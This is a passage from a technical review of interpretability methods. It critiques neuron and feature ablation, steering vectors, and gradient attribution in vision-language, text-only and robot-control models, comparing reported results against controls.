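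The nonsense is unsurprising because the noise was so large. It had a standard deviation of 0.5 for each number in the vector, which over about 5,000 numbers gives a random vector with a length of about 35. If the original weights were around 0.02, a typical size in such models, the original vector had a length of about 1.4. An active neuron would then add a random vector 25 times as long as its normal output. The normalisation step before the next block scales the total back down, which shrinks everything else in the running vector, including the information the model uses for grammar. The activation also multiplies the noise, so the random neurons may have been harmless only because they were nearly inactive.

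In a more controlled test, they trained a small change to each output vector that lowered its score for the original noun and raised its score for another. Changing "cat" to "monkey" made both models write "a white monkey sleeping in a tree". An edit fitted on one picture of a bird also changed "bird" to "cat" in the caption of a second bird picture, but didn't change the caption of a waterfall. The neurons evidently respond to birds in more than one image, and their output affects the caption. But this doesn't show that the model needed them to write "bird". A neuron that is active on birds but not on waterfalls could add a new word to the caption once edited, even if its original output had nothing to do with birds.

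### The two scores under the same noise

In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025) tested both scores on a third vision-language model, MiniGPT-4, alongside their own method. Their method first erases an object from the image and keeps the neurons whose activation at some image token falls by more than a threshold. Of these, it keeps those whose activation times gradient exceeds a second threshold. For the two older methods, they averaged each neuron's score over the image tokens and selected the same number of neurons.

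They added noise to the selected neurons' activations at every image token, at three levels, and generated captions for 90 images of 30 kinds of object. They counted how often the target object vanished from captions of images that contained it, and how often other objects survived in captions of their own images. Without noise, every caption mentioned its object. Subtracting the losses for other objects from the losses for the target gives a simple measure of how specific the damage was:

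| Method | Target object lost | Other objects lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 74.6% | 62.6% | 12.0 points |
| Vocabulary projection | 37.2% | 26.5% | 10.7 points |
| Two-stage filter | 77.1% | 30.4% | 46.7 points |

By this measure, the two older methods were about equally specific. Adding noise to the neurons that the gradient score found did more damage of every kind. Many of these neurons were in early layers, where noise passes through most of the network before it reaches the caption.

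The test was unfair to vocabulary projection, which Pan and colleagues designed for the last token. Most of the neurons it selected were in the final layer, where noise at the image tokens can't affect the caption because no attention layer follows. Adding the noise at the last token would have tested these neurons properly.

The two-stage filter probably owes much of its advantage to the erased images, because comparing the original and erased versions discards neurons that are active on almost any picture. Its developers also improved its results by setting both thresholds by hand for each image.

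### Why a collapsed caption is weak evidence

Adding noise to the neurons that the gradient score had selected for "bear" made MiniGPT-4 describe a bear as a long string of the letter R. The test counts this as a success because the caption doesn't mention a bear. At the highest noise level, "bear" disappeared from 92% of captions for bear images, but captions for images of other objects all lost the object's word too. The noise had broken the model's ability to write captions, so the loss of "bear" is almost no evidence of where the model represents bears.

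Garbled text can also hide an effect. Doubling the noise in the gradient-selected neurons for "bed" reduced the measured suppression from 49% to 17%, probably because the broken captions began to repeat "Bed Bath and", which contains the target word.

Collapse is a predictable result of noise this large. The noise had a standard deviation of 40 to 120, while Sato and Takagi selected neurons by looking for activation changes of at least 0.8 to 2.5, depending on the image. Adding noise to the neurons they selected sometimes produced repetition too, such as a pizza caption that got stuck on "cut up, and cut up". But the bear caption became a fluent description of "a large, dark-haired man standing on a rocky outcropping". It still mentioned the rocks but no longer mentioned the bear, which is much better evidence that the neurons carried something about the bear.

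Switching neurons off can cause a collapse even without added noise. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ranked LLaVA-1.5-7B's neurons by activation size and switched off the top ones. Switching off five was enough to make the model return empty captions for all ten kinds of object they tested, including dogs and pencil boxes. In InstructBLIP, it took between 1,200 and 10,600. Anyone who tested LLaVA's five neurons only on dogs could mistake them for dog neurons. The gradient score and vocabulary projection both multiply by activation, so either could rank such neurons near the top.

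Lu and colleagues distinguish fluent captions that describe the wrong thing from malformed text, and making the same distinction would improve the noise tests. Another safeguard is to fix the start of the caption and compare the log-probability of "bear" with those of other animal names, as comparing "malignant" with "benign" would have helped in the skin experiment.

### Neurons in newer models

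Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024) proposed a neuron attribution method in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, at a time when neuron attribution was less explored in multimodal models than in text-only ones. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) tests LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It first finds the attention heads that matter most to a task by replacing each head's output with the average of the others. It then replaces the outputs of the important heads again and scores each neuron by how far its vocabulary projection onto the correct answer falls. A neuron gets a high score only if its output favours the answer and its activation depends on an important head.

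Wang and colleagues tested the ranking by switching off the top neurons. This reduced performance more than switching off the neurons that earlier methods had selected, on both models and all four tasks, which included captioning and reading text in images. But these neurons matter for whole tasks, so the result doesn't replicate the earlier findings about individual objects. The score also can't measure image processing in the layers before a head, because replacing the head doesn't change those layers. Every neuron in them scores exactly zero, including any that supply the head with information about the image.

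## Removing and adding concept directions in multimodal language models

The neuron experiments did not settle whether removing one visual concept from a vision-language model harms its other abilities. Two studies from 2026 address this with directions instead of neurons. Batra and colleagues removed sparse autoencoder features and measured how many more questions the models got wrong. Deng, Ju and colleagues, in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added and subtracted differences of means and measured the effect on word scores and on the text. Neither study computed the answer's gradient along its directions, but the results of both affect how to interpret such a gradient.

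### How MMDiff selects features

Batra and colleagues' method, MMDiff, takes a sparse autoencoder for a text-only language model and continues training it on a vision-language model built from that language model. The training uses 50,000 questions about images, but only the activations at text positions. Because the training starts from existing features, each new feature has a counterpart in the original autoencoder, and comparing the two shows which features changed.

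To count as a spatial feature, a feature must pass four tests:

- The cosine between its old and new directions is in the lowest quarter.
- It is active on questions about images.
- Its odds of being active on a token are at least three times as high for spatial questions as for general ones, and it is active on at least 5 percentage points more tokens.
- It stays active when a neutral prompt, such as "Describe how the items are arranged", replaces the question.

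In LLaVA-MORE, a LLaVA-type model built on Llama 3.1 8B, these tests reduced about a million features to 711. In PaliGemma 2, which uses the language model Gemma 2 2B, they reduced 416,000 to about 1,400.

The tests measure when a feature is active, not whether the model uses it. They also don't ensure that the feature responds mainly to the image. When Batra and colleagues kept the text and replaced the image with a plain grey one, the mean activation of PaliGemma 2's spatial features fell by only 8%, compared with 37% for features involved in reading text in images. A feature for "left of" may therefore respond mostly to the wording of the question. Removing it could stop the model from processing the words "left of" correctly, even if the model still represents the arrangement in the image. Removing the same features while the model answers spatial questions without images would help show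 whether the removal affects language processing or visual perception.

### Removing a feature from every layer

Batra and colleagues remove a feature by projecting out its direction at three points in each of PaliGemma 2's 26 layers, for a total of 78 edits at each text position.

The same direction may have another role at other layers, so the result doesn't show that the feature matters at the layer where the autoencoder found it. A gradient at one layer estimates the effect of only one of the 78 edits. The image positions keep the direction, so attention can still carry its information from there to the text in another form.

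They tested each spatial feature on Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), a dataset of yes-or-no questions about whether a caption describes an image correctly. For each feature, they used questions about the relation on which it was most active. They also used questions from VQAv2 to check general ability.

| Model | Features reported | Mean drop in spatial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | 10 | 10.1 points |
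| PaliGemma 2 | 10 | 12.3 points |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 8 | 14.6 points |

No feature changed VQAv2 accuracy by more than 1.5 points. Removing ten random features from the same layers of PaliGemma 2 lowered spatial accuracy by 0.5 points on average.

These averages are somewhat inflated, because Batra and colleagues ranked the features by the drop itself and reported the largest. The effects of the random features had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so the ten largest drops among 1,400 such features would average about 3 points by chance. Selection therefore can't explain a drop of 12.3 points, but a typical spatial feature probably matters less than the reported ones.

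In the safety experiment on PaliGemma 2, removing the best feature for each of six categories of harmful request lowered the success rate of attacks by 24 points on average, compared with 9.7 points across all 1,061 candidate features. Batra and colleagues also had to filter out some features whose removal made the model produce broken text, which can be counted as safe when measuring attack success.

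Part of the spatial drop could occur because the model answers "no" more often. If the questions that activate a feature most are mainly "yes" questions, this shift would lower accuracy on them but hardly change accuracy on a balanced control set. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false captions would show whether this happened.

### Why a larger drop can be a worse result

Batra and colleagues also tried selecting features with only some of their tests. On PaliGemma 2, this changed the results considerably:

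| Selection rule | Change in spatial accuracy | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Same, and active on image questions | −15.9 | −26.3 |
| More active on spatial questions, and active with neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| All tests except neutral prompts | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All tests | −12.3 | −0.1 |

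The simplest rule beats the full method if they are judged only by how much spatial accuracy falls. But removing the features it selects lowers accuracy on general questions even more, so those features can't be specific to spatial relations. Only the results on general questions reveal this. The rule would still pass a comparison with random features, because its features lower accuracy by 15.1 points and random ones by only 0.5.

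The same applies to gradients. A direction that is necessary for almost any answer can have a large sensitivity on spatial questions and so appear near the top of a ranking by sensitivity. Measuring sensitivities on control questions as well would identify such directions with little extra computation.

The last two rows of the table are hard to compare. Every feature that passes all the tests also belongs to the larger pool selected without the neutral prompts. If Batra and colleagues had picked the features with the largest drops from each pool, the result for the larger pool could not have been worse. The 12.3 points are the average for the ten features with the largest drops, so the row with 1.0 must use another ranking. The improvement between the rows may come from the different ranking as much as from the neutral prompts.

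Two papers describe a further control differently. Batra and colleagues describe it as removing each spatial feature and testing the model on non-spatial relations, such as "wears" or "holds". *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026), which reports an earlier version of the LLaVA-MORE experiment, presents the same figures as the effect of removing random features. The earlier description is probably right, because each of these figures equals a whole number of questions from the spatial feature's own test set, such as 3 out of 277 or 13 out of 480. For PaliGemma 2, the figures are all multiples of about 0.22 points, which fits a single shared set of about 455 non-spatial questions.

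Random features, like random neurons, may be a weak control because many are nearly inactive. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) uses a stricter control on the multimodal model Chameleon-7B. It compares removing one direction with edits along 20 random directions, each scaled to change the activation at every token by as much as the removal does. Removing the real direction had an effect of 15.2 points, while the random edits averaged −1.9 with a standard deviation of 3.6. The size of the edit is therefore unlikely to explain the result. However, scaling makes the random edits less natural, because they subtract more of a direction than the activation contains.

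*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares matched features instead of directions, in the text-only model Gemma 2 2B. For each feature that responds to a single token, it removes five random features with similar activation at the same positions as controls. Removing the single-token features did more damage to the logits, even among the quarter with the weakest activations.

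Matching the size of the control edit can also reverse a conclusion. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) replaced the output of one block at a time in several image classifiers with its average. As a control, they shuffled the values of the same change among the channels, which preserves its size but not its content. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real edit lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled edit lowered it by almost exactly as much. In DeiT-Small, the real edit lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one. The test can therefore detect lost content, but in MambaVision most of the small loss came from disturbing that part of the network at all.

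### Tracing features to attention heads

Batra and colleagues used gradients in a different part of their study, to find the attention heads that supply a spatial feature. Their task score is not the answer's log-probability but the amount of the feature's direction v at the text positions:

F = Σ a_t·v

They run the model once on the original image and once with every visual token at the input replaced by the average visual token from 256 other images. The average tokens remove the content of the image but keep its typical scale. If z is a head's output at one token, attribution patching gives two estimates of how much the replacement matters:

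| Where they take the gradient | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Original image | \|(z_mean − z_original)·∇F(original)\| |
| Average tokens | \|(z_original − z_mean)·∇F(mean)\| |

They average these values over text positions and over the 100 examples that most activate the feature.

The estimates can differ widely if the feature responds nonlinearly to the head. Suppose the response is 1 − e⁻ᶻ, where z is the head's output, and z is 2 on the original image and 0 with average tokens. The estimated change is 0.27 using the gradient at the original image and 2 using the gradient with average tokens, while the true change is 0.86. Checking whether the estimates agree is therefore useful, but it doesn't replace an exact intervention.

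Because of the absolute values, a head that suppresses the feature ranks as high as one that supports it, and opposite effects at different tokens add up instead of cancelling.

Both estimates mostly picked out the same few heads in the middle layers. One head in layer 13 attended to the relevant objects in questions about "on top of", while low-ranked heads attended to less relevant regions. Batra and colleagues checked the ranking only by looking at attention maps, and never ablated the heads. An attention map shows which regions a head attends to, but not whether its output changes the feature or the answer. One could test the ranking by replacing the top heads' outputs with those from the average-token run, then doing the same for random heads in the same layers as a comparison.

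### Adding a concept to another image

For each concept, Deng and colleagues used 100 pairs of images, with the concept present in only one image of each pair. At each layer, they computed the difference between the mean last-token activations for images with and without the concept. They then added this vector, unscaled, to one layer at a time while the model described another image.

The image pairs were more closely matched for some concepts than for others. For objects, which they call entities, they compared a photograph with a copy from which an image editor had removed the object. For visual styles, they compared a photograph with a stylised version of it. They had no matched pairs for emotions and abstract concepts, so they compared different photographs, such as images of peace and images of war. Those vectors can include anything else that differs between the two sets.

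Deng and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the new description expressed the concept. The table gives the average success rate over the six models, using the best layer for each. It also gives the range of their "logit boost", which is e raised to the change in the concept word's logit.

| Concept type | Success rate | Logit boost |
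|---|---|---|
| Entity | 59% | 2.5 × 10⁷ to 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| Visual style | 26% | 5.5 to 8.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Emotion | 75% | 560 to 6.2 × 10⁸ |
| Abstract concept | 25% | 0.00009 to 3.6 × 10⁷ |

In one striking example, the researchers added the "fish" vector when the model was given a photograph of fruit, and it described a glass that appeared to contain a fish. However, they didn't compare the vectors with random ones of the same length. The success rates also include descriptions that use related words, and descriptions that expressed the concept both before and after the intervention.

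To check whether a vector imitates a real change in the image, Deng and colleagues divide its effect by the effect of the image change. With S as the logit of the concept word, the ratio is

ρ = Σ [S(without, plus v) − S(without)] / Σ [S(with) − S(without)]

The sums run over the image pairs. A value of 1 means that adding the vector raises the logit as much, in total, as adding the concept to the image. The values ranged from 0.78 to 0.98.

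This is less impressive than it looks, because v is the average difference between the paired activations. At the last layer, ignoring the final normalisation, the logit is a dot product u·a. If the N pairs tested are the ones used to fit v, as the formulas suggest, the numerator and denominator both equal N(u·v), and the ratio is 1 whatever v represents. The ratio is a real test only at earlier layers, because the later layers may respond nonlinearly and the real image also changes other token positions. Deng and colleagues don't say which layers their ratios come from.

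One of the ratios also fits poorly with the steering results. For abstract concepts in Gemma3-4B, the boost at the best layer was 0.00009, which means adding the vector lowered the word's logit by about 9, yet the ratio was 0.84. If both figures came from similar images, showing the model a real example of the concept would also have to make the word for that concept much less likely.

### When likelihood changes but the text doesn't

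A huge logit boost doesn't always put the concept into the text. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the boost for entities was 5 × 10¹⁰, equivalent to raising the logit by 25, but the success rate was 64%. For emotions, the boost was only 560, or about 6 logits, but the success rate was 79%.

The boost is a poor measure of steering's effect because it doesn't account for the other words' logits. If steering raises all logits by 20, each word has a boost of about 5 × 10⁸ but no probability changes. The average boost is even less reliable because a few extreme examples can dominate it. If steering raised a word's logit by 33 on one image in 5,000 and didn't change it on the others, the average boost would still be about 4 × 10¹⁰.

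Deng and colleagues found the clearest mismatch between boost and success rate when they added entities to plain white images. These images had the largest boosts, but the entity seldom appeared in the description. Images of random noise had smaller boosts and higher success rates. The researchers suggest that the model checks the concept against the image and suppresses it when there is no visual evidence. A simpler explanation is that the entity's word starts with a very low logit on a white image, while words such as "white" and "blank" start with high ones, so its logit can rise a long way without overtaking theirs.

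Steering at five times the normal strength didn't solve the problem. Boosts exceeded 10²⁵, but the success rate collapsed when the researchers added the vector in the last layers. For geometry problems, they used a vector for auxiliary lines, the extra lines drawn to help solve a problem. This vector raised the logits of words such as "parallel" but not of words that describe drawing a line, such as "connect", and accuracy hardly changed.

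The log-probability in a gradient score takes the other words into account, but it can change without changing the answer. The answer changes only when another word's logit becomes the highest, so the difference between the two words' logits is more informative. Suppose the logit for "left" is 6 higher than the logit for "right", and adding one unit of a concept reduces this difference by 0.5. To first order, the answer changes after 12 units. If real images differ by only 3 units of the concept, it affects the model's confidence but not its answer.

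Kousar and Zia found a similar difference in image classifiers. When they removed single blocks from MambaVision, the log-probability of the correct class sometimes fell slightly more than under the shuffled control, but its rank among all 1,000 classes fell about equally in both cases. The extra drop was therefore mostly a change in confidence, as happens when all logits shrink by the same factor.

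Answers can also change when the average probability doesn't. In the LLaVA-MORE experiment, removing a feature for "at the back of" lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on 94 questions, but Naghashyar and colleagues report a change of 0.00 in the mean probability. Removing a feature for "above" lowered accuracy by 15.5 points and the mean probability by 0.09. A small change can reverse an answer if the top answers had similar probabilities, and gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. An average log-probability gradient could therefore miss a feature like "at the back of" even if its linear estimate were accurate.

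### Compensation after removal

Deng and colleagues also subtracted their entity vectors from the activations. The entity then appeared much less often in the models' output, particularly when they subtracted the vectors in later layers. But the logit for the entity's word rose, with boosts of 10⁶ to 10⁸. The researchers conclude that the model compensates by using attention to retrieve the missing concept from the image.

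They infer this from the logit and didn't measure the concept's activation elsewhere in the network. The logits of all words may have risen together, so the word's probability may not have increased. The explanation also refers to cross-attention, but these models process image and text tokens in the same attention layers. Attention could still recover the concept from image positions, but subtracting a fixed vector may also remove more of the concept than was present and push the activation to an unusual value. Measuring the concept's component at later layers and the word's log-probability would show whether the model recovers the concept.

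Evidence from text-only models makes compensation plausible in general. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal that separates true from false. The researchers varied this signal from its normal strength to its opposite and measured how later components contributed to the verdict:

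contribution = baseline + γ × signal

If γ is negative, the component already works against the signal in the intact model. Removing the signal removes this opposition, which can look like a repair. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. This ratio may not be typical, because the researchers chose components whose outputs relate to words for truth or falsehood. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at other strengths fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

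The type of compensation determines whether a gradient and an ablation agree. Suppose a concept contributes 10 to the task score directly:

| Other component | Gradient times activation | Drop when the concept is removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Always contributes −0.3 times the concept | 7 | 7 |
| Adds 7 minus the concept, but only when the concept is below 7 | 10 | 3 |

If another part of the model offsets the concept at a constant rate, ablation and the gradient both give the concept's net effect, which is smaller than its direct contribution. If a backup becomes active only after the concept is removed, ablation gives a small drop, while the gradient in the intact model doesn't include the backup. Removing a quarter or half of the concept would help distinguish these cases, because the effect would grow steadily with the amount removed in the first case and level off in the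 second.

Ahmad and colleagues also point out that standard ablation removes different proportions of the signal from different inputs. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement moves its activation well below the false statement's value. Setting it to zero on the false statement exaggerates the signal instead of removing it. Some apparent compensation may come from edits like these.

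Backup components are easy to miss when researchers remove one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks attention heads in GPT-2 small, an older text-only model with eight known backup heads for a simple language task. Removing heads one at a time barely distinguished the backups from other heads (area under the ROC curve of 0.60). Measuring how much each head's importance grew after the main heads were removed raised the area to 0.94. That growth could come from a switch or an opposing slope. On the same task, Ahmad and colleagues found opposing slopes in seven of the ten heads they could test.

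Adding up the effects of single ablations can also understate their joint effect in image models. When Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type from MambaVision, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Shuffled edits compounded much less.

### Removing concepts in the vision encoder

Batra and colleagues edit only text positions, so the image tokens keep the concept. An edit in the vision encoder instead changes what the language model receives. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, built an interactive tool for such edits and tested it on LLaVA-Next-8B. They train a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on the model's CLIP encoder. For each word in the answer, they rank the features by their activity in the image patches the word attends to. The user can then set chosen features to zero and generate a new answer.

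Removing a single feature is often not enough to remove a concept, because related features can supply the same concept. The tool therefore groups features that are active for the same words in the output. For one underwater photograph, Lim and colleagues found four groups that matched four topics in the caption. Removing each group deleted its topic and left the rest of the caption intact.

They also used the tool to investigate individual mistakes. The model described an elderly person with a walking frame as sitting, and features related to wheelchairs and sitting were active. After two rounds of removing such features, the answer changed to "standing". For an ambiguous duck-rabbit drawing, they changed the answer from "duck" to "rabbit" by removing duck features and strengthening rabbit ones. In a third case, the model failed to recognise that a cup was on a gloved hand, although glove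 features were active. They corrected that answer by mentioning a mitten in the question, not by changing the features directly, so the case doesn't test the features by intervention.

These examples are hand-picked, and a user who keeps removing features until the model switches between two possible answers will sometimes succeed by damaging the image representation. Removing other, equally active features from the same patches would test for this. The ranking could also miss important features, since attention measures where a word's information may come from, not how a feature affects the answer. Ranking features by gradient times activation would estimate the effect of removing each one. Testing both rankings by ablation would show which one finds important features in fewer attempts.

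## How well gradients predict ablation and patching effects

Ranking features by gradient times activation is useful only if the products approximate the effects of removing the features. Guo and colleagues tested this most directly, comparing gradient predictions with about 43,000 ablations of sparse autoencoder features. All their models were text-only. The calculation would be the same in a vision-language model, but the accuracy they found may not carry over to features that respond to images.

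### The average effect of a stated edit

Their target is the first-order effect of an edit, averaged over prompts:

attribution = average of Δ(a)·∇S(a)

The score S is the log-probability of the right answer, measured in standard deviations across a task's prompts. The same feature has a different attribution for each kind of edit.

For zero ablation, multiplying a feature's average activation by its average gradient leaves out the edit-gradient covariance. Depending on the model, this covariance was larger than the product of the averages for 17–52% of feature-task pairs, and including it reversed the sign of the estimated effect for 4–26%. Using only the averages can therefore give the wrong direction for a feature's ablation effect.

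### Why recorded activations and outputs are not enough

Many researchers choose features without gradients, by correlating activations with outputs. These correlations can't determine what an edit will do, because an edit can move activations in directions the data doesn't cover. Similarly, heights recorded along a straight footpath on a hillside don't determine the slope to either side. Tilting the hillside around the path would change that slope without changing any recorded height.

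An edit can move an activation in a direction in which the recorded activations don't vary. Guo and colleagues prove that if the average edit lies even partly outside the span of the differences between recorded activations, the records are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. This applies to correlations, differences of means and probe weights. The gradient avoids the problem because it is computed from the network itself, so it measures the local slope in those directions too.

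The proof assumes that any such tilt is possible, and how well it applies in practice depends on the amount of data. In the evaluation, at most 11 prompts shared a task, an answer and a length, so the differences within a group spanned at most 10 dimensions out of thousands. Typically, more than 99.9% of a steering edit lay outside that span. With enough varied prompts, the span could fill the whole space, and the argument would no longer apply.

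Visual Concept Ranking uses ridge regression to build its concept directions from the activations on the probe images, so the directions lie in the span of those activations. The model's outputs on those images still don't determine the gradients along these directions, because a function's values at a few points don't determine its slope between them.

### Three sources of error in a linear probe

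A linear probe turns records into a prediction by regressing the output on the amount of a feature at the last token, then multiplying the slope by the average change that the edit makes. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between this prediction and the attribution always splits into three terms:

probe − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The Stein residual is the difference between the slope across prompts and the average local slope, so it is zero if the output is linear. The omitted-variable term appears when other parts of the activation vary with the feature but the edit doesn't change them. The probe uses only the average edit, so it can't include the edit-gradient covariance described above.

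They give a tiny example of each. The last column below adds the average change that the edit really makes:

| Term | Activation x | Output | Edit | Probe | Attribution | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | Two equal numbers | The second number | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

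In the last row, the probe predicts the real effect exactly, while the gradient predicts twice that effect. The three terms measure how far the probe is from a linear estimate, and that estimate can be wrong when the edit is large. Experiments are needed to determine whether the gradient does better in practice.

For steering in real models, the median attribution was only 3–5% of the probe's slope. Noise from fitting slopes to so few prompts does not seem to explain the whole gap, because a simulation with noise and no true gap gave medians of 7–23%.

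### Predictions against real ablations

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, using one sparse autoencoder at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included capitals, birthplaces, antonyms and arithmetic. They chose features using 7,063 prompts and evaluated the predictions on 1,755 others.

They set each chosen feature to zero at every token except the first and measured the change in the score. The gradient prediction used each prompt's own gradient. "Right sign" counts only ablations that had some effect:

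| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe | Correlation with real effect, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 | 0.97 |

The probe gets the sign right less than half the time, mostly because the researchers counted predictions of no change as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for any feature that is inactive there. Probes that average over all tokens rarely had this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases, so they are not a good substitute for the gradient.

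In the two Gemma models, the gradient predicted the signs of effects much more reliably than their sizes. With a correlation of 0.57, a linear fit explains only about a third of the variation in real effects. The gradient had lower error than the probe, but the probe tends to predict effects that are far too large, so a constant prediction of zero might also have lower error. The table therefore can't show how much of the gradient's advantage comes from useful information.

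Replacing each prompt's own gradient with the average gradient from similar prompts raised the error in all four models, from 0.009 to 0.032 in Llama and from 0.082 to 0.091 in Gemma 2 9B. Visual Concept Ranking averages gradients over a whole probe set, which discards the differences between prompts and makes the effects of removals harder to predict.

### Two features and the word "Turkish"

Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that uses only activations and outputs ranked 39 features for this task. Zeroing the top-ranked feature makes an edit 97 units long but raises the probability only to 0.353. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature makes an edit 24 units long and raises the probability to 0.403, so this feature had been suppressing "Turkish".

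The gradient predictions convert to probabilities of about 0.352 and 0.41, close to both results. The edit to the top feature is long, but the gradient along it is almost zero, so their product is small. Neither the edit's length nor the feature's original rank is a good guide to its effect.

Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, and they required a task on which selecting features by gradient had worked better. The example illustrates how the two rankings can differ, but it isn't additional evidence for the gradient.

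On the same task, gradients predicted the wrong direction of change when ten features were zeroed at once for "Italy's most widely spoken language is". For the ten features with the best statistical scores, the summed gradient predictions gave a rise of 0.18 standard deviations, but the log-probability fell by 0.14. For ten features chosen by gradient, the predicted rise was 0.32, but the log-probability fell by 0.07. The predictions for two of these features, tested one at a time, were close to the real changes. Zeroing ten features usually changes the activation several times as much as zeroing one, and removing one feature can change the effect of removing another.

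### Larger steps

For very small steering steps, the gradient predicted the response almost perfectly and had the right sign for all 380 combinations tested. This is mostly a check that the code works, since a derivative is by definition the response to a tiny step. The typical change in the answer's probability was under 0.1%.

The more informative steps were as large as the feature's strongest activation in the data. Steps of that size changed the most likely first token in 5–22% of cases, depending on the model. For features from the statistical ranking, the typical prediction was still accurate, but 4–24% of responses differed from their predictions by more than half. With steps five times as large, that share rose to 65–74%.

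As steering grew stronger, gradients became unreliable sooner for choosing the single most effective feature. Guo and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and task to see whether the feature with the largest gradient also had the largest response per unit of steering. The two matched in all 28 combinations for steps of one standard deviation, in 16 at the strongest natural activation, and in 5 at five times that activation. Guessing would be right in about 3 of the 28.

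These comparisons also somewhat overstate the gradient's accuracy, because they average the response to adding a feature with the reversed response to subtracting it, which cancels much of the error from curvature. Suppose the gradient predicts that adding the feature raises the score by 3 and subtracting it lowers the score by 3, but the actual changes are a rise of 1 and a fall of 5. The average is 3, so the prediction appears perfect although it is wrong for both edits. This matters for log-probabilities, which flatten near zero and so typically respond more to removing evidence than to adding it.

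In all 28 combinations, zeroing up to ten features chosen by gradient changed the score on new prompts more than zeroing groups chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope. Gradient selection also had a larger effect than the statistical method from the "Turkish" example in 23 of the 28, but this advantage was less certain, with a confidence interval that included zero. The test favors gradient scores because they estimate exactly this kind of ablation, just as deletion tests favor occlusion.

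### Two robot-control models

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with exact patching in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements for a robot. They tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, which both feed the output of a vision-language model into a smaller network that generates the movements.

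They left the images alone and changed the instruction, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", naming an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleting the text. Their score was the error of the predicted movement compared with a recorded demonstration. They estimated the effect of restoring each layer's attention output from the original run, then checked a subset of layers by actually restoring it:

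| Model | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| π0.5 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| π0.5, without swapped directions | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Ranking the layers by gradient gave nearly the right order in GR00T but was almost useless in π0.5. Leaving out the swapped directions improved the rank correlation, but not enough to rule out chance at the usual 5% level.

The gradient's worst errors in π0.5 came from swapped directions at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14. It predicted changes between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the real changes were between about −0.05 and −0.35, with the opposite sign and at least 38 times as large. For the other instructions, the gradient mostly underestimated the effect. Wulff and Cangelosi say in one place that the underestimates were worst in early layers and in another that they grew towards later layers. The second description leaves out the swapped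 directions, which may explain the difference.

The score is an error, so restoring a useful layer should lower it and produce a negative value. Yet the paper treats negative values in late layers as surprising and suggests that other layers are compensating. This apparent mismatch doesn't affect the correlations as long as both measures use the same sign convention.

A correlation of 0.95 also doesn't show that the estimated effects are the right size, since doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged. And Wulff and Cangelosi used the gradient estimates to choose which layers to check, so an important layer with a small estimate could have gone unchecked. Two models are too few to tell which of their many differences made the gradient work in one and fail in the other. Wulff and Cangelosi propose that the response to directions in π0.5 has a threshold or saturates.

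Attribution patching needed two forward passes and one backward pass per example. Exact patching needs another forward pass for every layer and token position tested. The paper gives no running times, but a rough count suggests that exact patching is feasible here. GR00T's movement generator has 32 layers, so restoring each whole layer once takes 34 forward passes in total. If a backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, attribution patching takes the equivalent of four, so exact patching is eight or nine times slower. The extra time is reasonable when the gradient estimate may be as poor as it was in π0.5. Testing every token position separately would multiply the difference.

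### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

The linear estimate fails in two well-understood ways in text-only transformers. Kramár and colleagues designed corrections for both and combined them in a method called AtP*.

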